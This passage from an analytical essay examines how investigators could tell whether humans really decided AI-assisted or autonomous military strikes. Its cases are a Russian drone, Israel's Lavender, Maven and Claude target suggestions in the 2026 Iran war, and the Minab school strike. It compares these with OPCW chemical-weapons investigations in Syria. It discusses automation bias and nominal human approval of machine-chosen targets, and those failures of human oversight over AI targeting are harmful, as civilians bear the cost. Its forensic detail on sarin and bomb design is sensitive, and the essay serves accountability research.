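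The evidence for autonomous use in the fatal attack is weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It never reached the object it had supposedly selected, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall. A log showing that the computer had locked onto a tank before the crash would settle the question, but neither account mentions such a log. Meduza also notes that reporters photographed computers from two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article.

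Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. The deaths and the type of drone are not in doubt, but the published evidence shows only that the computer probably chose the target.

Even if the drone worked as the officials believe, people had chosen the petrol station and the computer chose what to hit there. Selecting a tank looks like the last step of terminal guidance if the target was the station, but if the target was the tank, the computer selected it. On the CCW chair's reading, it would matter whether the planners had identified those particular tanks or only specified tanks as a class. The terrain images show where the drone was going, but not how much its crew knew about what stood there. No one could have approved the final choice in flight,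 so an investigator assessing the quality of control would have to judge the decision to launch.

Meduza cites Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, as saying that Ukraine's armed forces are testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Because he was a minister recently, his statement is good evidence of capability, and probably of configuration and use in the tests, though he may have had reasons to exaggerate. He did not have to reveal which strikes were autonomous. The wreckage that might show this falls on Russian-held territory, so outside examiners would depend on the Russian army to preserve it and give them access.

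## Whether human approval was a real decision

Nobody can approve the final choice of target on a drone with no command link, but in many other attacks a person does press a button to approve the target. One officer might compare a truck with recent photographs and look for signs of civilians, while another would approve anything the computer proposed, even a school bus. Both would leave the same accurate log of approval, but in the second case the computer effectively chose the target, even though a person approved it.

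Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. A reviewer with this bias may act on a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas 2022), a UNIDIR study, notes that AI worsens both automation bias and the opposite problem, in which operators trust a machine too little.

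### What experiments have found

Some of the clearest measurements of how much people defer to AI suggestions come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who rated breast scans after being told that an AI system was suggesting ratings. The researchers controlled the suggestions and made 12 of the 40 in the main test wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group fell from about 82 per cent to about 46 per cent.

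Holbrook and colleagues simulated drone strikes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw a series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent. Although they had reason to doubt their memory of a picture they had barely seen, they had no good reason to trust the robot more.

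Training also seems to matter. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, and those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias. An investigator would therefore want the reviewers' training records as well as their approvals.

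None of these experiments tested officers choosing real targets, so the percentages do not apply directly to war. The experiments do show that a person can take part in every decision and still add little protection against the machine's mistakes.

### Lavender

Human Rights Watch (2024) describes Lavender as an Israeli military tool that rates people in Gaza by their suspected affiliation with Palestinian armed groups, so that the army can label them as targets. Lavender does not attack anyone, so it is not an autonomous weapon system. The dispute is about how much the officers who approved its proposals contributed to the decision.

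Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, reports that the army used the system with little human oversight. In an extract published by Longreads (2024), a source says that officers normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the system had marked someone. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes an intelligence source who approved dozens of targets a day and claimed to have contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

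The report relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. The Guardian published a similar account, but The Conversation makes clear that the Guardian's account relied on the same six people, so it does not independently confirm the report. The six had direct experience of the system and agreed on important points, but outsiders cannot tell whether they were typical of the officers who used it.

The army replied that the data is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). This does not contradict the claim about 20-second reviews, because an officer with full authority to reject a proposal can still approve it after a glance. To rebut the claim, the army would have to show how long the reviews took and what officers looked at.

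Airwars reports that Lavender identified 37,000 potential targets at one stage. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review them all in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At an hour each, the same job would take roughly 18 years of full-time work. The army had more than one reviewer, so the length of the list does not prove that the reviews were short. A low daily total could also mislead an observer into assuming that each review took much longer than it did. If the source's "dozens" of approvals a day means 60, then at 20 seconds each they took only 20 minutes in total.

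An officer who confirmed only that a target was male would have stopped an attack on a wrongly marked woman but not on a wrongly marked man. +972 reported that Lavender had an error rate of about 10 per cent, a figure the Inquirer also cites. If that rate applied to the whole list, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

Outsiders could investigate who died and whether they had links to armed groups, but that would show how accurate the attacks were, not how carefully officers approved them. They could also interview more officers, preferably from different units. The best evidence would be the software's record of when each officer opened a case, which files they viewed and when they approved the attack. Nobody has published such records, so the 20-second figure remains credible but unverified.

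### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform for the American armed forces. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and electronic communications on one screen. It can generate and rank lists of targets and recommend which unit should attack. An officer can select a target and a way of attacking it by clicking on the same screen.

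Other reports use the figure of 1,000 differently. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the American military used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to identify about 1,000 targets in those 24 hours. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested them from within Maven. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" and works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

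If Claude suggested 1,000 targets and the United States and Israel struck those same 1,000, reviewers rejected almost none. If most of the strikes came from older lists, the figure does not show how often reviewers rejected Claude's suggestions. The published reports do not make clear which happened.

Even if all 1,000 targets needed a new review that day, the time available for each depended on the number of reviewers:

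average time per target = number of reviewers × hours each worked ÷ number of targets

| Reviewers | Hours each worked | Average time for each of 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 24 | 29 minutes |
| 20 | 12 | 14 minutes |
| 2,000 | 12 | 24 hours |

The two larger staffing figures come from a comparison that Airwars reported. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that a 20-person team using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nobody has published how many people reviewed targets for Iran. If every target needed two separate reviews, the times in the table would halve.

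Reviewers may also have started long before the war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that thousands of people had compiled American target lists over many years, and that military lawyers scrutinised them. Reviewers would then have looked at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. By the White House's count, the military struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, so the first day was roughly three times as busy as the average. This fits an attack that began with a stock of prepared targets, though the attackers might also have front-loaded the campaign for other reasons.

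Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small". He may well be right, but the number of strikes does not prove it. To check this, an outsider would need staffing lists, shift records and the date somebody first reviewed each target.

### The school in Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab. O'Connor puts the deaths at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media put them at 182. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile. The site had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, and the American targeting file did not reflect the change.

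Albergotti's sources blamed people rather than AI, saying that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. A computer comparison of old and new images might have detected the new walls and separate entrance, but it was unclear whether anyone had requested one. Crootof (2026) also holds the Pentagon responsible in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*.

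Later reports suggested that the software had affected how people worked. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found flawed intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on Maven. According to a summary by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, an American analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

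Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, however, cites CNN sources who said that senior commanders, in a rush to provide targets, bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that these warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform.

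Staff who assumed the file was current because the system hadn't flagged it would be showing automation bias. Overriding a warning would not be automation bias, because the commander would be going against the system. It would be a real decision to accept old intelligence, but the commander probably would not have judged whether this particular building was still a military site. Both could have happened, with different people or different warnings. To find out, an investigator would need to know what each person saw on the screen before approving the strike.

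The case also shows that a long review is not enough. Analysts had years to correct the file, and one of them spotted the problem. But the reviewers who mattered apparently never saw the analyst's note, and more time with the same outdated file would not have helped them.

### An inquiry that nobody outside can read

The Pentagon announced an investigation in March 2026 and gave it to a general from outside Central Command. Cohen reports that the general submitted the findings in April, and that Central Command then kept them and restricted the interviews to a handful of officers. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the usual third stage of its damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. An American official said the investigation was meant to replace that stage and blamed the delay on failures going back years. One of Cohen's sources thought both reviews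 could have happened at the same time.

In July, lawmakers demanded the findings of the Pentagon's probe (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. O'Connor wrote on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote, that the Pentagon had still not released the report.

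Outsiders have had to rely on anonymous officials and informed guesses. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but that does not establish whether the human had enough information to decide.

A military may not know whether AI contributed to one of its strikes. In February 2024, an American attack in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. That month, a senior Central Command official said machine learning had helped identify targets in the wave of more than 85 strikes. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting process. The spokesperson later said the military had "no way of knowing" whether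 this was one of the strikes the official had described.

If that is accurate, the strike record did not preserve where the target came from. Whitworth had said his agency attaches a standard disclosure to intelligence products made with AI. If that disclosure stayed with a target until the strike, an investigator could at least identify the approvals that automation bias might have affected.

### Measures of a real decision

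Review times are useful if investigators can see the time for each case, not only the average. A thousand reviews averaging 86 seconds might include 900 that took ten seconds and 100 that took about 13 minutes. A very short time is strong evidence against a careful review, unless somebody had already examined the target. Because an officer can leave a file open without reading it, a long time is only weak evidence that the review was careful.

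Investigators cannot tell how carefully reviewers work from the share of proposals they reject unless they also know how often the system is wrong. Suppose 10 per cent of one system's proposals are wrong, and careless reviewers reject 5 per cent of the wrong proposals and 1 per cent of the correct ones. They reject 1.4 per cent overall. If only 0.5 per cent of another system's proposals are wrong, careful reviewers who reject 80 per cent of the wrong proposals and 1 per cent of the correct ones also reject about 1.4 per cent overall. An army could also raise its rejection rate without any extra care by telling officers to refuse a few proposals at random.

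A sealed recording of the operator's screen could preserve the information displayed, which would show whether a careful decision was possible. Investigators would look for the age of each image, the confidence level displayed, any warnings and any signs of civilians. The recording would help distinguish an operator who overrode a warning from one who never received it, although it would not show what the operator noticed.

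Investigators could also count the independent sources that the reviewer consulted. Three reports that repeat one old database entry count as one source. In Minab, Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, which were independent of the American targeting file. A reviewer who had checked those listings would have had a real chance of finding the mistake.

The most informative measure would be how many planted errors reviewers catch. Testers would insert false proposals among the real ones, such as a former barracks that is now a clinic, and count how many the reviewers reject. Of 50 planted errors, the careless reviewers in the example would catch two or three, and the careful ones about 40. Airports already test X-ray screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons among the scans of real bags.

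An investigator can also use this measure to calculate how much protection the approvals provide. If 10 per cent of proposed targets are wrong, 9.6 per cent of the targets that the careless reviewers approve are still wrong. With the careful reviewers, the share would fall to about 2.2 per cent.

Planting errors in a live targeting system would be dangerous unless the software reliably blocked them from reaching a weapon. Armies might prefer to plant them in exercises, where reviewers are rested and know somebody is watching. An army that ran its own test could also choose easy errors or warn its staff. Outsiders would learn more if they wrote the errors themselves and the army could not predict when they would appear, but that would require access to a secret system.

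Researchers can study the consequences of attacks without such access. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, analysed early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm; civilian harm rose when the military introduced the technology. This is useful evidence about the whole operation, but harm can also rise because an army attacks more often or in more crowded places. A terrible mistake doesn't prove automation bias either. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and according to O'Connor, investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel.

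### Which standard the approval must meet

Even with complete records, two investigators could disagree about whether an approval was a real decision because they expect different things of the human. Gubrud and Altmann want the commander to be able to distinguish combatants from civilians and weigh the likely harm without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data. Under their standard, the commander must hold fire if the available information is not enough for this.

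Taken literally, this standard would prohibit much ordinary remote piloting. Software compresses and stabilises a drone's video before the operator sees it, and a radar image cannot be produced without processing. A more workable version would let software produce the picture but require a human to work out what it shows. The standard would still let an army use AI as an additional safeguard. A computer could point out a new wall around a school, giving the commander another reason not to attack, as long as the case for attacking did not depend on the computer.

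Several states accept a looser kind of control. Puscas describes three ways to exercise it: limiting the weapon's parameters (such as the types of target), limiting where it operates, and keeping a human able to intervene. She quotes the CCW experts' 2020 report, which noted that effective control "may not necessarily equate to direct, manual control". On this view, a commander can control a weapon by specifying before launch what it may attack, where and for how long, and need not approve each target.

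That approach is sensible for a weapon that attacks radars in an empty desert. It is riskier where civilians live, because a commander could set very broad limits or rely on outdated information about the area. The limits provide real control only if the person who sets them has good reason to expect that everything the weapon may attack within them is a lawful target.

| Attack | Gubrud and Altmann's standard | Control through parameters |
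|---|---|---|
| An officer recognises a military truck in live video and orders a strike | Met, if ordinary video processing is allowed | Met |
| An officer approves a person marked by Lavender after 20 seconds, checking only sex | Not met | Possibly met, if commanders had set adequate limits on whom, where and when to attack |
| A loitering munition searches an empty desert for air-defence radars for 30 minutes | Not met, because nobody assessed the individual target | Met, if the area was still empty |
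| A commander approves a fixed site from an outdated file and bypasses a warning | Not met, because the information was insufficient | Met only if the standard does not require current knowledge of the site |

The two standards also require different evidence. To apply Gubrud and Altmann's standard, an investigator needs to know what the commander saw, how much of it came from a machine's judgement, and whether the rest was enough to base a decision on. A short review by an officer who relied on the machine would probably fail that standard. To apply the looser standard, the investigator needs the orders, the limits programmed into the weapon and the intelligence about the area. The time spent approving an individual target might hardly matter.

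States have not agreed on either standard. Yu cites a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats led the removal of several safeguards from the September 2026 CCW text, including a requirement for human review before attacks on targets selected by AI. An investigator with a perfect record of a 20-second approval could establish what the officer did, but would have no agreed rule for deciding whether the review was enough.

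## Comparison with chemical weapons verification

Investigators of chemical attacks can apply an agreed rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its more than 190 member states to make, keep or use chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check compliance, and by July 2023 they had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The OPCW has also investigated attacks in a country whose government would not let its team in, and investigators of drone strikes would often lack access too.

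### Declared chemicals and declared plants

Many chemicals used to make weapons also have peaceful uses, so the convention sorts the most important ones into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains mustard gas, nerve agents such as sarin, and a few ingredients with almost no other purpose. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, such as thiodiglycol, which goes into inks but can also be made into mustard gas. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics.

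States must declare plants that handle more than a threshold amount of these chemicals, which is one tonne a year for most Schedule 2 chemicals and 30 tonnes a year for Schedule 3. Inspectors visit some of the plants, compare the records with the equipment and stocks, and may take samples. Before the pandemic, they made about 240 visits a year to the nearly 5,000 plants liable to inspection, or one visit per plant every 20 years on average. They visit plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals more often.

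A drone's processor is dual-use in much the same way as a Schedule 3 chemical, but a quantity threshold would be much less useful for processors. Chemical weapons need a lot of material. The bomb that Syria designed for sarin weighed 350 kilograms, and an army would need tonnes of ingredients for a useful stock. An autonomous drone needs only one small computer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses the Chemical Weapons Convention as one of its templates for controlling the chips that train the most powerful AI models. The comparison is more convincing there, because such training takes thousands of chips.

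Inspectors can also detect sarin production by looking for one of its two ingredients, methylphosphonyl difluoride (DF), which has almost no peaceful use. They can ignore the other, isopropanol, because it is a common disinfectant. An autonomous drone has no equivalent of DF, since cameras, processors and image-recognition networks all have everyday uses. Anyone can also copy a targeting program without reducing a stock that inspectors could check.

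### Managed access and challenge inspections

Chemical companies feared that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. The negotiators responded with managed access, rules that let the host hide secrets as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit the inspectors to buildings they pick at random and restrict sample analysis to checking for scheduled chemicals. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern another way.

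Limiting inspectors' access works at a chemical plant because they have a narrow question that they can answer with an instrument. A mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by the masses of their fragments, can show that a sample contains no sarin without revealing how the plant makes its products. No instrument can show that a program contains no autonomous mode. Logging off a drone's computers would also hide what inspectors most need to examine. Mittelsteadt's plan to divide a weapon into secret and open zones is the closest equivalent, but an army would have to build its weapons that way from the start.

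Managed access matters most in a challenge inspection, which a member can demand anywhere on another member's territory, at declared or undeclared sites. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and may then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the site's perimeter. In that time a chemical plant's operators could move its drums, but they would struggle to remove every trace of nerve agent from its pipes, seals and soil. An army, by contrast, could replace the software on every drone at a base without leaving any visible sign.

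No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A request is an open accusation, it may reveal what the accuser's spies know, and an inspection that found nothing would help a guilty state look innocent. Governments doubted for years that Syria's declaration was complete, but they pursued the matter through consultations. A treaty on autonomous weapons could copy the right to demand an inspection, but its members might be just as reluctant to use it.

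### The sarin attacks at Ltamenah

In March 2017, armed groups fighting President Bashar al-Assad's government held Ltamenah, a small town in north-west Syria. An OPCW fact-finding mission concluded that sarin attacks had very likely taken place there on 24 and 30 March, but it had no mandate to say who was responsible. Another OPCW team, the Investigation and Identification Team, took up that question in June 2019, and its findings are in OPCW (2020).

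The Ltamenah team never saw the craters, because Syria refused to recognise the team or cooperate with it. OPCW (2017), the fact-finding mission's report on the second attack, notes that immediate access to a site gives the best chance of collecting evidence. Baker and colleagues observe that verifiers could presume a state has broken the rules if it refuses to cooperate. The team did not presume this, and instead interviewed 20 people, obtained help from 16 states, and worked with samples that others had collected.

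Those samples reached the OPCW late. People at the site took soil from the first crater two days after the attack, and the fact-finding mission received it in August. A metal fragment from the same crater arrived in February 2018, almost 11 months after the attack. To check that nobody had swapped or contaminated these items, the team questioned the people who had handled them and compared their accounts with videos from the time. A forensic institute confirmed where the videos had been filmed. The team set aside another fragment because its origin was uncertain and its chain of custody (the record of who had held it and when) was incomplete.

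Once the OPCW had a sample, the rules were stricter. Its own laboratory checked the codes and seals, split the sample and sent portions to two designated laboratories (outside laboratories that have passed its proficiency tests). Each shipment included control samples, some with the relevant chemicals and some without, so the OPCW would have known if a laboratory had wrongly reported sarin in a clean control.

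The laboratories found sarin in the soil and on the fragment, along with by-products and impurities that depend on the raw materials and the production method. The OPCW had samples of DF from the stockpile that Syria gave up after joining the convention in 2013. Three laboratories analysed five of these samples, and one laboratory used two of them to make sarin. The resulting chemicals strongly correlated with those from Ltamenah. According to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*, the team identified a key component linking the two. The team knew of no other state or group that made sarin in this way.

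The bomb remains pointed to the same source. Specialists judged from the shape and wall thickness of the fragment from the first crater that it was probably part of the nose of an M4000, a bomb that Syria had designed to carry chemical agents. The M4000 holds the ingredients in two separate compartments. Shortly before the crew loads the bomb onto an aircraft, a paddle breaks the membrane between the compartments and mixes the ingredients. Investigators had two filling plugs and part of a mixing paddle from the second attack. Specialists had considerable difficulty opening them and found chemicals characteristic of Syrian sarin inside, so it is very unlikely that somebody had put the chemicals there afterwards.

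Witnesses described an explosion quieter than an ordinary bomb's. They also described people with pinpoint pupils and trouble breathing, which are symptoms of sarin poisoning. Flight data and a local network of aircraft spotters placed a Syrian Su-22 jet over the town at about six o'clock on both mornings. On 30 March, the jet left Shayrat airbase at 5:36 and returned at 6:03. Only the Syrian air force flew Su-22s in the area.

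The team also tested the Syrian government's suggestion that its opponents staged such attacks, and judged it implausible. It conceded that somebody with the right amount of explosive could have made similar craters from the ground. But they would also have needed parts of the right bomb, with the right chemicals inside, and would have had to set off the explosion as a Syrian jet flew over. Despite that effort, they would have done very little to publicise the first attack.

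The team concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian jets had dropped sarin bombs on both days, affecting at least 16 people in the first attack and at least 60 in the second. This standard requires enough evidence for an ordinarily prudent person to believe the conclusion, which is less than a criminal conviction requires. The team's coordinator stressed in remarks published by the OPCW (2020) that its findings were about facts, not law. The detailed chemical comparison is in an annex that only member states may read, so independent chemists cannot check what is probably the strongest part of the case.

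The team investigating the attacks at Ltamenah identified the air force brigade responsible but could not establish who had given the order. The attacks were illegal regardless, because nobody may lawfully order a sarin attack. For a drone strike, who or what made the decision would be the main question. Examiners of the Molniya drones at Zaporizhzhia could tell which country had built them, but even an investigation as good as the one at Ltamenah might not establish whether a person or a computer had chosen the target.

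### What Syria had not declared

When Syria joined the convention, it said that it had chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026). The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017* recounts that some 1,300 tons of its chemicals were then removed from the country and destroyed. By January 2016 the OPCW had confirmed that everything on Syria's declaration had been destroyed. The attacks at Ltamenah came 14 months later. Syria had also said that, before it joined, it converted 2,000 chemical bombs into ordinary ones and used them, but inspectors had neither the documents nor the remains to confirm this.

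Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor let the inspectors look further. Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026) reports that more than 100 other sites may have been involved in the programme. If all of them were, Syria had declared only about a fifth of its sites. In March 2026 the inspectorate reported that it was drawing up a complete inventory of sites, equipment and munitions, which OPCW (2026) describes as a comprehensive reassessment.

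That May, searches turned up more than 70 undeclared rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin, according to the radio station Hit 96.7. The rockets included the type used in the August 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus (UN Geneva, 2026). *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) puts the death toll of that attack at roughly 1,400. Syria has since declared another production facility and two storage facilities. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, their first verified destruction of chemical munitions in Syria since 2014 (Al-Monitor, 2026). *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) describes the destruction of a first missile in November.

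Some of the bombs match those from Ltamenah, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. The match supports the 2020 attribution, because Assad's government had claimed it destroyed or used all its M4000s by November 2013. The new government has a motive to expose its predecessor, but OPCW inspectors took part in the search and could examine the munitions themselves. The bombs do not show who ordered the attacks, but documents might. The OPCW is analysing 34 sealed boxes of them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*.

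Inspectors correctly found that Syria had destroyed the chemical weapons it declared, but they learned little about what it had kept until the government fell. Auditors of sealed attack records would face the same problem if an army registered some of its drones and hid the rest.

Syria's incomplete declaration still helped investigators, because the DF it gave up was chemists' only stockpile sample to compare with the sarin from Ltamenah. Armies could similarly deposit copies of their drones' software to help examiners identify programs found in wreckage. That comparison would probably be less useful, though. Syria's hidden sarin had the same chemical profile as its declared stock, perhaps because a new production process would have been expensive, whereas an army could deposit a harmless version of its software and fly another at almost no extra cost.

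### Why sarin is stronger evidence

The main difference between the two kinds of investigation is whether physical evidence can show that a rule was broken. Sarin does not occur in nature, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows it only in small quantities for purposes such as research and protection against chemical weapons. If investigators find sarin in a bomb crater and can rule out contamination, they have shown that somebody used a prohibited weapon, and the remaining question is who used it. Explosives and armed drones are legal, and an explosion looks the same whether a person or software chose the target. An investigator who has recovered every fragment of a drone may know who launched it and still not know whether the attack broke a rule on autonomous weapons.

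Sarin is also easier to find after a delay than the contents of a drone's working memory, which are lost as soon as the power fails. Sarin evaporates quickly, but laboratories still identified it on a fragment they received almost a year after the attack. Planting evidence may be easier in a drone too. A forger would have struggled to put the right chemicals inside a jammed filling plug, whereas anyone with access to an unprotected memory chip can add a file.

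The argument depends partly on what the law prohibits. If states banned possession of any drone that can select its own targets, the targeting program in an intact wreck could itself be evidence of a violation, much as sarin is. Examiners would still have to show that the program did more than terminal guidance, but they would not need to reconstruct a particular attack. The elements that CCW experts agreed on in 2026 do not include such a ban.

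### Tear gas and chlorine

Chemists face a similar problem when the law depends on how a chemical was used. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use riot-control agents such as tear gas against rioters but forbids their use as a method of warfare. A laboratory can identify CS, a common tear gas, but the molecule is the same whether police or soldiers used it. In November 2024 the OPCW reported finding CS in a grenade and in soil from a trench at the front in Ukraine. The location suggested that the gas had been used in warfare, which chemical analysis alone could not show.

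Chlorine use is even harder to verify, because factories and waterworks use the chemical in large quantities and it leaves no trace as distinctive as sarin's. On 25 March 2017, between the two sarin attacks, a cylinder came through the roof of Ltamenah's cave hospital and released a yellow gas that affected at least 30 people. Soil near the cylinder contained more chloride than soil 50 or 150 metres away. Even so, the OPCW team wrote that no single chemical would directly prove the use of chlorine gas and its origin, and the medical records were not conclusive either.

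The team based its case mainly on how the cylinder arrived. The cylinder was about 38 centimetres wide, and the hole in the roof was at least 50. Marks on the cylinder's sides suggested that it had been fitted with a steel frame, which would have let a crew roll it out of a helicopter. Spotters had reported two helicopters leaving Hama airbase about 15 to 20 minutes before the attack, and witnesses saw one of them drop the cylinder. The government's opponents had no aircraft in the area. The team again found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force was responsible.

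These cases weaken any claim that chemical evidence is enough by itself, but people on the ground could observe the missing facts. They could see that chlorine dropped through a hospital roof was not meant for water treatment, and soldiers in a trench could tell that they were not at a riot. When a drone dives on a truck, witnesses can see that it is an attack, but they cannot see how the target was chosen, because that happened inside a computer or in a distant control room.

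| What investigators find | What it shows | What they still need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Sarin in a bomb crater | Somebody used a prohibited weapon, if contamination is ruled out | Who used it |
| Chlorine compounds near a burst cylinder | Chlorine was probably released there | That somebody released it to cause harm, and who |
| CS in a trench | A riot-control agent was present | That somebody used it as a method of warfare, and who |
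| Fragments of an armed drone with an AI processor | An armed drone struck there and may have been able to select targets | Whether a person chose the target |

### Which institutions states could copy

States could set up a standing team to investigate drone strikes. Its members would gain experience with each case and have procedures in place before an attack happened. Whether states could create such a team may depend on which body makes the decision. In November 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW team that had attributed chemical attacks in Syria. In June 2018, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation identify the perpetrators itself. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state could have blocked a similar decision there.

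The UN General Assembly can act by majority. In 2016 it created a body to collect and preserve evidence of serious crimes in Syria, and it could create a similar body for drone strikes. That body could accept wreckage and testimony from any state willing to share them, but it would have no right to enter a control station or demand an army's logs. The Security Council had ordered Syria to give the OPCW immediate and unfettered access, but Syria still kept the Ltamenah team out.

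The team would also have to be selective. The OPCW team started with 33 incidents, chose nine to focus on, and spent about nine months on the three at Ltamenah. It prioritised attacks with many casualties and plenty of reliable information. In a war with thousands of drone attacks, a team using the same rule would favour strikes like the one that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia and miss autonomous attacks on isolated soldiers, which few people witness.

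Accredited laboratories would be easier to set up. An organiser could test them by sending copies of drone memories with known contents. Some would contain a working autonomous mode, some only terminal guidance, and some neither. Only laboratories that reliably told them apart would receive real cases, and two laboratories would examine each drone independently. The laboratories would have an advantage over chemists because each could work from an identical copy of a memory chip's contents, which testing would not use up.

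Examiners of military drones have no reference material comparable to what chemists have for sarin. The OPCW's laboratories can identify sarin, and they had Syrian DF, a sarin precursor, for comparison. States would also have to agree on a test for autonomy, whereas sarin is already defined as a specific molecule.

Custody rules need the least political agreement. The OPCW accepts that in most wars one of the parties will reach the site of an attack before any independent investigator. It therefore looks for photographs, videos and witnesses that can confirm how a sample was collected and who held it afterwards. An army that recovers a drone could keep the same kind of record from the moment it finds the wreck. Its engineers would want to open the drone at once to learn how to defeat others like it, but they would have to wait until someone had copied the memory and deposited its hash. A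 neutral laboratory would also eventually need the original computer, because the hash cannot reveal tampering that happened before it was made.

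## Comparison with nuclear verification

Nuclear inspectors rarely have to find out who or what made a decision. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for nuclear material in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, counted each other's missiles and bombers. Scientists have also worked out ways to confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead without learning how the warhead is built.

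### Plutonium by the kilogram

The IAEA starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. It also estimates how long the state would need to convert the material into the metal parts of a bomb if its factories were ready and tested.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
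|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

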